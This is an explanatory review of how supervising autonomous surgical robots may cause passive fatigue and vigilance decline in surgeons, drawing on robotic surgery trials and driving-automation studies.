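# Passive monitoring fatigue in surgeons supervising autonomous phases of an operation

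## What a surgeon does while the robot operates

In supervised surgical autonomy, a robot carries out a task or a phase of an operation by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it or take over. To close a wound, for example, one robotic arm pushes a curved needle through both edges and sweeps the loose thread aside. The other arm grips the needle, draws it out, pulls the stitch tight and hands the needle back for the next one. In *STITCH*, Hari, Kim and colleagues (2024) programmed a robot at Berkeley to do this on a practice pad, and each stitch took two to three minutes. In an operation, the surgeon would sit watching the magnified picture on the screen, with a stop control within reach, and would keep both hands off the instruments for the whole row of stitches unless something went wrong.

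An autonomous phase is a stretch of an operation that the robot performs while the surgeon supervises. It reduces the surgeon's physical work, and it may also change the kind of fatigue the surgeon feels. Active fatigue comes from sustained effort, while passive fatigue comes from monitoring with little to do. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events without missing them. A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to the human, whether the machine prompts it or the human starts it. The concern is that a surgeon who has watched a robot work without faults for a long time will notice a fault late or take over badly, despite having less active fatigue. Most of the evidence for this comes from drivers and laboratory volunteers, so its relevance depends on how closely a supervising surgeon's situation resembles theirs.

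### The supervisor's duties

During an autonomous phase the surgeon has to:

1. follow the plan, which means knowing what step the robot is on and what it should do next;
2. spot a deviation, such as a needle entering too near the edge or a clip closing on the wrong tube;
3. stop the robot before the deviation does harm;
4. resume by hand, from wherever the robot has left the instruments and the tissue.

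To everyone else in the room, a surgeon who is following every movement and one whose mind has wandered look much alike until the robot errs. Ken Goldberg, who works on STITCH, uses the term "augmented dexterity" for robots that perform subtasks under a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice", and staying ready is the hard part of the surgeon's job.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), two robot arms removed the appendixes of live rabbits, using software that had learned from recordings of a surgeon's own instruments. The supervising surgeon placed the instruments, checked that their starting position resembled those in the recordings, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to enter each phase of the operation, because the program meant to recognise the phase from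 video matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of control steps. The robot could not switch on its electrosurgical current, which cuts tissue with heat, unless an operator's interlock allowed it.

This supervisor had to press a key, but only to make up for a weak phase detector. A better detector would remove that task and leave the supervisor with nothing to do but watch.

Other designs put the human's work at the beginning. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot cuts through about five centimetres of chicken skin. A person first draws the line of the cut on the camera image, and grasps and stretches the skin by remote control. The robot then cuts by itself, predicting after each step where the cut has gone and adjusting its path if it has strayed. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, describe a similar sequence for robots that steer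 catheters through blood vessels. The software proposes a plan for a subtask, the clinician approves it, and the system carries it out under close supervision.

What is left for the surgeon also depends on which subtasks the robot performs. For catheter procedures, Yang and colleagues would automate the most difficult subtasks first, such as steering from the aorta into the vessels of the brain. The clinician would then only be watching during the part where problems are hardest to fix by hand. Yang and colleagues also suggest having the robot do something simple, such as suctioning blood, while the surgeon deals with a complication. Passive fatigue is hardly a concern in that case because the surgeon is busy.

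### Levels of autonomy in surgery and in driving

Engineers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. The level names vary a little between authors. The division of work below follows *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* for Levels 1 to 5 and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* for Level 0.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything. |
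| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps complete control; the robot adds dexterity. |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot executes specific subtasks under the surgeon's supervision. |
| 3 | Conditional or supervised autonomy | The robot performs entire tasks; the surgeon oversees them and can intervene. |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot carries out complete procedures with minimal human intervention. |
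| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates without any human involvement. |

Authors apply the scale inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared at Level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0* gives Level 4 to robots that mill bone under a surgeon's supervision, though they seem closer to Level 3 by the definitions in the table. The assigned level matters less for fatigue than whether someone has to keep watching the robot, which is necessary at Levels 2 and 3.

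*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* points out that the surgical scale borrows from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At Level 2 of the driving scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to act without warning. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to take control.

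The surgical and driving scales do not match number for number. A surgeon overseeing a Level 3 robot must keep watching, so the demand on attention is like that on a Level 2 driver. Results from Level 3 driving, where a chime or message alerts the driver, apply only to surgical robots that can detect their own problems and call for help. In a silent failure, meaning a fault that the automation does not announce, the surgeon must notice the problem unaided.

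### What hospitals already use

Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery involves no autonomous phase. With the da Vinci, the dominant system for keyhole surgery, the surgeon controls every movement of the instruments from a console. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded only 6% of the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 at Level 3. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that surgeons were still in control in hospitals in September 2026.

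Bone surgery is the main exception, and has been for a long time. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how the ROBODOC system prepares a knee for an implant. The surgical team fixes titanium pins in the patient's leg as landmarks and takes a CT scan. Software turns the scan into a cutting plan, the surgeon verifies it, and the robot mills the cavity while the surgeon supervises. This works because bone is stiff, so a plan made from the scan still fits when the cutting starts.

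Yip and Das contrast it with the MAKO system, in which the surgeon holds the cutting tool and the robot only blocks it at the edge of the safe region. They see little technological reason for the surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute the design mostly to what regulators would approve. However, the design keeps the surgeon physically at work.

Knee surgery is moving further in this direction. The implant maker Zimmer Biomet bought Monogram, a robotics company whose semi-autonomous knee robot the FDA had cleared in March 2025 (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). MedTech Dive reported that Monogram had also completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, as part of a trial of 102 procedures. It also reported that Zimmer Biomet's chief executive told investors in late 2025 that the fully autonomous version would go on sale in late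 2027 or early 2028.

Clinicians also supervise machines outside orthopaedics. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then run a programmed sequence. Robots also deliver preplanned radiation to targets in the brain while a clinician supervises. Hari and colleagues give hair restoration as another example.

Surgeons therefore already watch robots work on patients. But these robots follow a fixed programme on a target that hardly changes shape, so the surgeon knows the path in advance and can recognise a deviation from it. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves with the patient's breathing. A surgeon watching a robot sew bowel has to judge whether an unexpected movement is a mistake or a sensible response to the tissue, and years of supervising robots that mill bone may not be much preparation for that.

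### Soft tissue, from STAR to late 2026

The best-known early system is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). In 2016 it stitched two segments of bowel together in a live pig under supervision. The team had to make a large incision to reach the intestine, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. By 2022 STAR could join bowel by keyhole surgery. In four live pigs it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. It relied on near-infrared markers on the tissue and on planning rules that engineers had written by hand.

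STITCH, the wound-closing robot, used ordinary needles and thread with no markers on the tissue, and it needed a supervisor. Earlier robots had managed single steps, such as passing the needle between grippers, about 90% of the time, but a stitch takes several steps in a row, and five steps at 90% each would all succeed only 59% of the time. Working alone over 15 trials, STITCH averaged 2.93 stitches before it failed and never finished a full wound. In a second set-up, it could ask a supervising surgeon for help up to twice per trial, and the surgeon made one recovery movement and gave control straight back. With this help, STITCH averaged 4.47 stitches and finished the wound in 20% of trials.

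With that help available, STITCH averaged 2.25 stitches before an intervention. At 142 seconds a stitch, the robot alerted its supervisor about every five minutes, which left little chance for attention to lapse. Because the robot signaled when it needed help, the trial could not show whether a surgeon would have caught the same failures unprompted.

The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiments of 2025 went much further. A gallbladder drains through one tube, the cystic duct, and receives its blood through another, the cystic artery. A surgeon must clip and cut both before removing the organ. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do this part by imitation. One model takes in video and outputs the next step in words, and a second model turns the words into movements. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 tasks involved: grasp the neck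 of the gallbladder, put three clips on the first tube and cut it, then do the same to the second, returning to a home position after each clip and each cut. The robot completed all 17 without human intervention on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training.

The robot operated on gallbladders already removed from the animals, so there was no breathing and no real bleeding. For the training recordings, people had already dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, a delicate part of the operation, and had left out about 10% of specimens because of unusual anatomy. During the test runs, the robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Nobody had to correct the robot, though, which is a large change from STITCH in a single year.

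The robot made mistakes and corrected them itself. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once before the planning model redirects it to one, and a gripper missing the gallbladder and trying again. If a supervising surgeon stops the robot at every error, the benefit of its self-correction is lost, but waiting to see whether it recovers leaves less time to step in. A surgeon who had already seen it recover a dozen times might reasonably wait. The planning model reviewed the scene every three seconds. It was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed and 70% of the time about which correction to make.

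Work on live animals has started to catch up. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which a robot performed three assisting tasks in a live animal: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips. Their own robot also cut with electric current, and it completed the appendectomy in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a software guard on the arms' joints halted the arms at the hand-over, before they had carried out any command on the tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The robot made only one attempt per animal, all on a single day, which is too little data for a useful estimate of how often a surgeon would have to take over. The one failure was also the easiest kind for a supervisor to handle, because the robot stopped itself while the surgeon was already paying attention to it.

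In two other recent animal studies, a person did the surgery, so neither is an example of a long autonomous phase. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) covers two gallbladder removals in live pigs, with 56 and 32 minutes of active console time, in which a person operated the robot remotely. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera autonomously through complete operations on live animals while the surgeon operated the whole time.

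### How long the watch lasts

The robot was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds in the three successful rabbit operations, a little over a minute in all. The gallbladder runs took just over five minutes, according to Українська правда's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*, which relays a Guardian report. Six stitches at STITCH's pace would take about 14 minutes. STAR's bowel joins needed many more stitches and were probably the longest soft-tissue phases anyone has supervised, but they were done in only a handful of pigs. As of late 2026, an hour spent supervising a robot as it dissects or sews a patient's soft tissue is mostly a forecast.

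The forecast is plausible. The Johns Hopkins group's previous robot performed tasks that lasted a few seconds each, as The Robot Report noted, and the next one performed 17 such tasks in sequence. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, still finds the evidence for autonomous surgery mainly preclinical, but predicts that surgeons will shift from operating by remote control to allocating tasks, overseeing them and intervening when the robot's performance drifts. Surgeons may also have to monitor early systems for longer because the robots are slow. In a preliminary comparison, the gallbladder robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon.

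Reliability currently limits how long an autonomous phase can be. The SRT-H team observe that every task in a sequence has to succeed, so the chance of failure grows as the procedure gets longer. Hospitals are unlikely to allow an hour-long autonomous phase until robots fail very rarely. By then, the supervising surgeon may go through many operations without seeing a fault, but will still have to catch one when it occurs.

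## How watching produces fatigue

Research on monitoring gives reason to doubt that surgeons recover from fatigue while they supervise a robot. Surgeons usually think of fatigue as the result of sustained effort. In October 2025, the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) wrote that operating takes continuous concentration, that fatigue builds up over the hours, and that gaps in the schedule let the surgeon recover. On that view, a surgeon would also recover during the half hour that a robot spends sewing.

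### Active and passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue in *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001). They attributed active fatigue to constant adjustments, such as those a driver makes in busy traffic. Suturing by hand makes similar demands on a surgeon. Desmond and Hancock described passive fatigue as developing over hours of apparently doing nothing, and they expected automation to shift drivers from active to passive fatigue.

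Active and passive fatigue can both leave a person tired and reluctant to make an effort, so they are hard to tell apart by feel. But they call for different treatment, because taking work away should relieve active fatigue but may make passive fatigue worse.

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, induced active and passive fatigue separately. They put 108 students in a driving simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to steer against frequent gusts of wind. A second group sat in a fully automated car and watched two red diamonds on the display, ready to press a control if either turned into an arrow, the signal that the automation had failed. The automation never failed. A third group drove normally. Before and after the drive, everyone filled in a questionnaire on distress, worry and task engagement, which combines energy,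 interest and concentration.

The students in the automated car reported the lightest workload and lost the most engagement. Partial eta squared, an effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.74 for the loss of engagement in the automated group, 0.32 in the normal driving group and 0.14 in the wind group. The wind group became more distressed than the others but finished more engaged than the normal drivers.

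The students in the automated car had plenty to look at, because the team had lined the road with schools, farms, shops and pedestrians. A fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, also attributes passive fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to see. A vivid, magnified picture of the bowel is therefore unlikely, by itself, to protect a surgeon from passive fatigue.

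In a second experiment, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions. Everyone then drove by hand for four minutes on a straight road without wind. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Students who had been watching the automation took 1.38 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds after normal driving and 1.16 seconds after driving in wind. They took 1.02 seconds to steer away, compared with 0.65 seconds for the wind group. Most of the students hit the van, including all 28 who had watched for 30 minutes.

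The watchers had been driving by hand for more than two minutes when the van appeared, so the time needed to find the controls does not fully explain their delay. They had also kept to their lane more steadily than the wind group, and an observer judging only by steering would have thought them the better drivers.

The participants were students with an average age of 19, and an experienced surgeon with a patient on the table may do better. A delay of 0.16 seconds also matters less with a robot that takes two minutes per stitch than it does in driving. The greater worry in surgery is that the same loss of engagement might keep the surgeon from noticing a bad stitch at all.

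### Five explanations

Psychologists disagree about why watching causes fatigue, and their explanations imply different remedies. The entries below are inferences from each explanation, not results from studies of surgeons.

| Explanation | Rest | More to do | Rewards | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching drains a limited supply of attention | Restores the supply | Drains it faster | Little help | Helps if it spares the drained supply |
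| Capacity shrinks to fit a light task | Little help | Keeps capacity up | Little help | Helps only if it adds work |
| Thoughts drift away from the task | Brief help | Holds attention | Some help | Helps |
| Effort goes to something more worthwhile | Some help | Helps if the work seems worth doing | Helps most | Helps if it adds interest |
| Biology sets a ceiling | Helps | Cannot raise the ceiling | Modest help | Modest help |

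Joel Warm and his colleagues treat attention as a resource that monitoring uses up. A watcher has to keep comparing what is happening with what should be happening, which is hard work even though the watcher looks idle. Grier et al. (2003), a group that included Warm, linked failures of vigilance to a decline in this resource rather than to falling arousal. They also pointed to evidence that watching imposes a substantial workload and can be very stressful.

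If harder monitoring tasks are more tiring, a surgeon judging whether each needle entry is a millimetre too close to the edge will tire faster than one watching for a dropped needle. Several experiments reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) found that performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, and others found that rest periods at least partly restored it. The length of the rest may matter. Helton and Russell (2012) tested very short interruptions, and the title of their paper, *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, suggests that these may not be enough to maintain attention.

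Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that a person's available attention shrinks during a light task and cannot expand quickly enough when the task suddenly becomes hard. A surgeon could follow twenty clean stitches without difficulty and then have too little attention to work out why the twenty-first has torn the tissue. This could happen even to a well-rested surgeon early in the watch. Rest would not help, because resting is an even lighter task, but useful work would. By this account, the surgeon who had to press a key at each phase of the rabbit appendectomies was better off than one with a perfect phase detector would have been.

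Saxby and colleagues note that Young and Stanton also found slower braking after automated driving. In the van experiment, the lightest task again led to the slowest reactions. However, two and a half minutes of manual driving did not return the watchers to normal. Either capacity recovers slowly or an empty, straight road was too easy to restore it. Reduced capacity is also hard to distinguish from capacity taken up by something else, because both leave less attention for the task.

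**Mind-wandering.** A third group of researchers thinks that surgeons still have attention available but turn it inward. The surgeon keeps looking at the needle while thinking about the next patient. These lapses come and go, so the surgeon might catch one fault and miss an identical one a few minutes later. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies in which people reported more unrelated thoughts as a task went on, and others in which they performed better when the task was more varied or engaging. Schwartzman et al. (2025) list a tendency to mind-wander, along with stress and motivation, among the reasons some people's vigilance declines more than others'.

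Some anecdotal support comes from surgery. Moulton and co-authors, as reported by HealthLeaders, observed surgeons and concluded that routine leads to automatic behaviour without close attention. One surgeon told them that bile duct injuries "always happen in easy gall bladders", and recalled chatting during the case in question. That surgeon was operating by hand, and a supervising surgeon would have even less to bring their attention back to the operation. However, a single remark made in hindsight doesn't show how often such lapses happen.

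Thomson and colleagues built a theory on mind-wandering in which the supply of attention stays constant while control over it weakens. In 2016 they also argued that much of the vigilance decrement comes from a change in how readily people respond, and less of it from a loss of perception. For example, a surgeon might see that the needle is at an odd angle but let it pass because nothing has gone wrong so far. Fraulini et al. (2017) objected that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked decades of work on expectations, workload and individual differences, and had used "task engagement" in an unusual sense. Later results support Thomson's side on the narrower question of perception. Two analyses from 2023 found that reluctance to respond and momentary lapses reliably predicted the decrement, while loss of sensitivity did not.

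**Effort withdrawal.** According to the opportunity-cost model of Kurzban and colleagues, people weigh the value of staying on a task against the value of doing something else, mostly unconsciously. A surgeon who has watched the same robot sew for months without a fault gains little from watching the next stitch. Attention moves elsewhere even though the surgeon knows what a fault could do to the patient. It should return when watching seems worthwhile again.

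In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) used money to test this model against resource theory. Photographs faded into one another every 0.8 seconds, and participants pressed a key for each city scene but not for the occasional mountain. Everyone began with $18. In one version, each wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents, so the amount left to lose shrank over the ten minutes. In the other, a wrong press on one specially marked mountain would cost the whole $18. Participants did not know when it would appear, so the full $18 remained at stake throughout.

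Performance declined in the small-loss version. In the large-loss version, it held steady in all three groups that had already done ten minutes of the task. When people did the large-loss version first, one group declined and another did not. If watching simply used up a supply of attention, the prospect of a large loss should not have prevented the decline. However, each group had only about 18 people, and the task was short. In another experiment, by Reteig and colleagues, a reward improved performance only briefly.

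A supervising surgeon also faces one large loss at an unknown moment. Unlike Esterman's participants, who knew the marked mountain was coming, a surgeon with a reliable robot has good reason to expect that nothing will go wrong.

In the driving experiments, students who watched the automation did not report focusing less on the task than normal drivers did, so they had not consciously given up, but they could have withdrawn effort unconsciously. A better test is to make the task harder once people are tired. Matthews and Desmond did something close to this in 2002 and found that fatigued drivers steered worse on straight roads but not on curves. The drivers seem to have tried harder on the curves, which should be difficult for people whose supply of attention is depleted.

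The two theories predict different dangers in the operating room. If a long watch depletes attention, the surgeon will do worst in a demanding complication, such as heavy bleeding. If the surgeon has instead withdrawn effort, the bleeding will bring their attention back, and the greater risk is a silent failure that looks much like a normal stitch. Saxby and colleagues only tentatively favoured effort withdrawal, because they gave every student the same easy test drive.

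Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that training and motivation can do little about the biological limits of attention. They cite evidence that perceptual sensitivity rises and falls rhythmically during monitoring, that experienced meditators also decline eventually, and that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the vigilance decrement but do not eliminate it. If they are right, even the most conscientious surgeon's attention will decline during monitoring. They propose changing the job by rotating people, having the automation adapt to the operator, and limiting how long anyone watches.

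Sharpe and colleagues accept that the evidence is inconclusive and that motivation has a real but modest effect. The steady performance in Esterman's large-loss groups is hard for them to explain, although ten minutes may be too short to reach a capacity limit. A decline that affects everyone also need not come from a fixed capacity, because everyone might tend to shift effort away from unrewarding tasks. Their practical advice is sounder than their biological explanation, since a hospital would be unwise to rely on telling surgeons to concentrate, whatever the cause of the decline.

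None of the five explanations accounts for all the results. The sharpest conflict is over whether to give the watcher more to do. In one experiment by Luna and colleagues, vigilance declined under both low and high mental load but not under a moderate load. This pattern would reconcile many of the findings, but a later study did not reproduce it.

Supervising autonomous suturing could combine both problems, because the surgeon has to make fine visual judgements throughout but goes long stretches without needing to act. The driving results suggest that giving the surgeon more to do would help. But a second task that also required close looking could take away attention needed to watch the needle.

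### How researchers measure the state

The simplest method is to ask people how sleepy or tired they are. Engagement questionnaires, like the one in the van experiment, also cover interest and concentration, so they can detect when someone is awake but no longer involved. With either method, people usually have to interrupt the task to answer or wait until it ends.

Cameras can track the eyes continuously. A common measure is the share of time the eyelids cover most of the pupil, which helps detect drowsiness but would miss a surgeon daydreaming with open eyes. The choice of measure also affects when fatigue seems to begin. Researchers using eye measures put the onset in drivers at about 42 minutes, while others who judged facial expressions during automated driving put it at 15 to 35 minutes.

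Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers often look at alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that tends to strengthen as people become less alert. Zhang, Ma and colleagues combined EEG with ratings and a detection test in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (2021). Forty-eight drivers each spent an hour in a simulator, half in automated cars and half driving by hand, on either a dull or an interesting route. For the detection test, they had to brake whenever a picture appeared at the side of the road, which happened about once a minute.

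Between 30 and 40 minutes into the drive, drivers in automated cars took 1.77 seconds to respond to pictures, compared with 1.41 seconds for those driving by hand. They responded in time to 81% of the pictures, compared with 93%. The gap disappeared in the next ten minutes and came back in the last ten. Drivers stopped every ten minutes to fill in a form, which may have refreshed them.

Alpha waves were stronger during automated driving on the dull route in the same two periods. This result needs caution because the paper reports identical test statistics for the periods that differed and the periods that did not. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an alpha threshold for passive fatigue. On the same recordings they used to derive it, the threshold identified 90% of the fatigued recordings but wrongly flagged 30% of the alert ones. An alarm with that false alarm rate would soon become a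 nuisance to alert surgeons.

The drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness did not reflect the difference in detection. Average sleepiness rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale over the hour, but did not differ reliably between automated and manual driving. With 12 drivers in each of the four groups, the study could have missed a small difference in sleepiness.

A surgeon supervising a robot can feel rested without being ready to intervene. After keeping their arms still for half an hour, the surgeon has less strain to notice and may well feel fresh, but readiness depends on following the stitches closely enough to recognise a bad one and correct it in time. Supervision also gives surgeons poor feedback on their attention. A surgeon whose attention slips while sewing by hand will often see the result in the next stitch, but one who stops following a good robot sees nothing go wrong.

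Monitoring can cause fatigue even in people who have slept well. Zhang and colleagues told their drivers to sleep well beforehand and tested them in the morning. Sleep loss is a separate cause of fatigue, and a surgeon coming off a night on call would have both.

### Is it only boredom?

Boredom probably explains part of the effect, since the students in the automated car found their drive less challenging than normal driving. But if boredom were the whole explanation, taking the wheel should have woken them up, and they were still slow after more than two minutes of driving. The emergency did not seem to raise engagement either. Students who filled in the questionnaire after meeting the van scored about as low as those in the first experiment, who had met no emergency.

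The stress that Grier et al. describe is also not typical of boredom alone, although it may not occur in every monitoring task. In the first driving experiment, students who watched the automation rated their workload as low and were no more distressed than normal drivers. Watching a robot place stitches could be more stressful, because the surgeon has to make fine judgements about tissue and is responsible for the patient.

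Hancock has raised a more serious objection, that the vigilance decrement arises largely because laboratories make people keep an artificial watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance. Surgical supervision would also be an imposed watch, so Hancock's criticism may apply to the design of the surgeon's job as much as to the experiments. People do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace. A surgeon has some of that control when starting each stitch, but very little when watching an uninterrupted row of stitches.

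Rest periods help in vigilance experiments, but participants stop watching during them. A surgeon supervising a robot still has to catch the next bad stitch, even during a light spell. An autonomous phase would therefore count as a proper break only if someone else took over the watching.

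## What surgical studies show about relief from workload

Many people who work on surgical robots expect autonomy to leave surgeons less tired, although research on monitoring suggests that supervising an autonomous phase could tire them in a different way. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a common belief that partial autonomy is the next big step for robotic surgery, because a robot could take over the monotonous, time-consuming subtasks and leave the surgeon more energy and attention for the critical steps.

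*Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) explains why surgeons might welcome help from automation. Robotic surgery is easier on the arms than keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, but much of the strain becomes mental. The surgeon controls several instruments and often the camera as well. Older systems give no sense of touch, so the surgeon has to judge how hard an instrument is pulling by how the tissue looks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which performance declined markedly after about two hours at the console. They suggest that AI might partly automate repetitive tasks such as suturing.

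Both papers also give reasons to doubt that less work is always better. Agarwal and colleagues link errors to low workload as well as high, because people with too little to do become inattentive. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* acknowledges that the surgeon must still supervise, but its proposals for evaluating automated subtasks focus on the robot. It describes workload questionnaires as having little use unless something goes wrong. A team that followed this advice could show that a robot sews well without finding out whether the surgeon was any less tired.

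### Automatic suction

An assistant at the bedside usually keeps the surgeon's view clear of blood. Newer suction tools let the surgeon do this from the console, but the surgeon has to stop sewing each time.

A group at Purdue University built a robot arm that suctions blood automatically. A neural network finds the blood in the camera image, and the arm moves the suction tool to the largest pool. *SACHETS* (Barragan, Chanci and colleagues, 2021) compared this with suction that participants controlled themselves. With the automatic arm, participants finished a surgical task 161 seconds faster, had less blood in view and reported a lower workload.

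The next version of the arm began to suction only when software detected high mental workload in the user. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained this software on recordings of students' brain activity and eye movements to tell high workload from low. The software classified workload correctly about 80% of the time at best.

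The students practised until they were proficient with the robot. The next day, they passed a needle through a practice model while its cavity filled with mock blood, both with automatic suction and while controlling the suction tool themselves. The results below are for ten students, although the paper's methods section lists eight.

| Average per run | Student controls suction | Automatic suction |
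|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 seconds | 334 seconds |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| First main instrument idle | 48% of the time | 21% of the time |
| Second main instrument idle | 55% of the time | 37% of the time |
| Workload rating (six ratings out of 10, added up) | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Workload index from brain activity and eye movements | 0.585 | 0.527 |

These figures give a saving of 152 seconds, but the paper's discussion reports 162 seconds. The discussion also reports a single figure of 32% for the cut in idle time, which is roughly the relative reduction for the second instrument and less than that for the first.

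The workload ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire that most of these studies use. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. All six ratings improved with automatic suction. The index based on brain activity and eye movements also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the suction tool sometimes blocked the students' view, which added some mental work.

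In *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance* (2024), Yang, Barragan and colleagues tested the workload-triggered arm on nine surgical trainees. The software recognised the demanding bleeding episodes with 77.9% accuracy. The trainees performed better with the arm and reported a lower workload, which this time their gaze and brain activity also indicated.

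The robot does seem to reduce workload, but the result depends on what it is compared with. In all three experiments, participants without the robot had to do two jobs at once. In an ordinary operation, a human assistant would hold the suction tool, so some of the benefit may come from having any assistant at all.

The trigger could also miss a surgeon whose mind has wandered during an autonomous phase. Barragan and colleagues trained the software to recognize low workload from recordings of students passing the needle with no bleeding. These students were still operating, only under easier conditions. An inattentive surgeon might well produce a "low workload" reading too, and the system would treat it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

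### Automatic cameras

A surgeon at a da Vinci console usually controls both the instruments and the camera, pressing a pedal to switch between them. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist an operating surgeon, and about 70% of them dealt with camera guidance, which is meant to relieve the surgeon of moving the camera. The studies generally reported benefits, such as a lower workload, shorter task times or less physical strain. All 32 used simulations, practice models or tissue from dead animals.

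One of the more realistic tests involved building a new bladder from a piece of bowel, which surgeons do for some patients who have lost their own. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues (2021) gave doctors 30 centimetres of pig bowel to measure, mark for cutting and sew into shape. The automatic camera followed either one instrument or the midpoint between the two, and the doctor could take back control with a pedal. Twelve doctors took part, four residents and eight urology specialists. Ten finished the task with both the automatic camera and the usual manual control.

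Da Col and colleagues found that the automatic camera saved no time overall, but the instruments spent less time out of view. The doctors gave it an average usability score of 73.25, above the 68 that usually counts as good. They did not score the manual camera, so the result suggests they found the automatic one acceptable but doesn't show whether they preferred it. The researchers did not measure workload or fatigue.

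In *AutoCam* (2025), six people did a one-handed training exercise with the main camera alone, with a fixed second camera, or with a second camera that moved by itself. They rated physical demand and time pressure lowest with the moving camera, but also found it the most frustrating. None of the differences was statistically significant, though with so few people only a very large difference would have been significant.

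These camera studies mostly compare automation with a surgeon who does everything. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* used a human camera assistant as the comparison, which is closer to ordinary keyhole surgery. Its robot identifies the surgeon's current step and what the instruments are doing, and predicts where the surgeon will want to look. Surgeons removed kidneys from two live pigs with its help, and the team removed the second pig's other kidney with a human assistant operating the camera.

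The surgical team reported less mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration with the robot than with the human assistant. The two operations with the robot took 25.8 minutes on average, and the one with the human assistant took 21.0. The team attributes the difference mainly to wiping the lens, which was more awkward with the robot. But the two operations with the robot were done by different surgeons. One with 27 years' experience took 16.2 minutes, and one with five years' experience took 35.4. The slower operation and the one with the human assistant were both on the second pig, so the comparison on that animal is 35.4 minutes against 21.0.

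During the longer operation, the robot misclassified swollen bowel as connective tissue and moved the camera wrongly. The lens sometimes touched the bowel and became smeared, and people had to take over the camera four times. The less experienced surgeon therefore had the most trouble with the robot, although less experienced surgeons might seem to benefit most from help.

### Muscle and brain measurements

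The same project recorded muscle and brain activity, but during work on a practice model rather than in the pigs. One surgeon repeatedly performed a simulated gallbladder operation, with either the robot or a person guiding the camera. Each run took about two minutes.

As a muscle tires, its electrical signal shifts towards lower frequencies. In a muscle that bends the left wrist, the median frequency shifted by 8.7% with human assistance and by 0.6% with the robot. Signal strength in a left thumb muscle rose by 22.4% with the human and fell by 20.8% with the robot. The team thinks a steadier picture spared the surgeon extra left-hand movements to keep the tissue in view, but cautions that signal strength fluctuates during real surgical movements.

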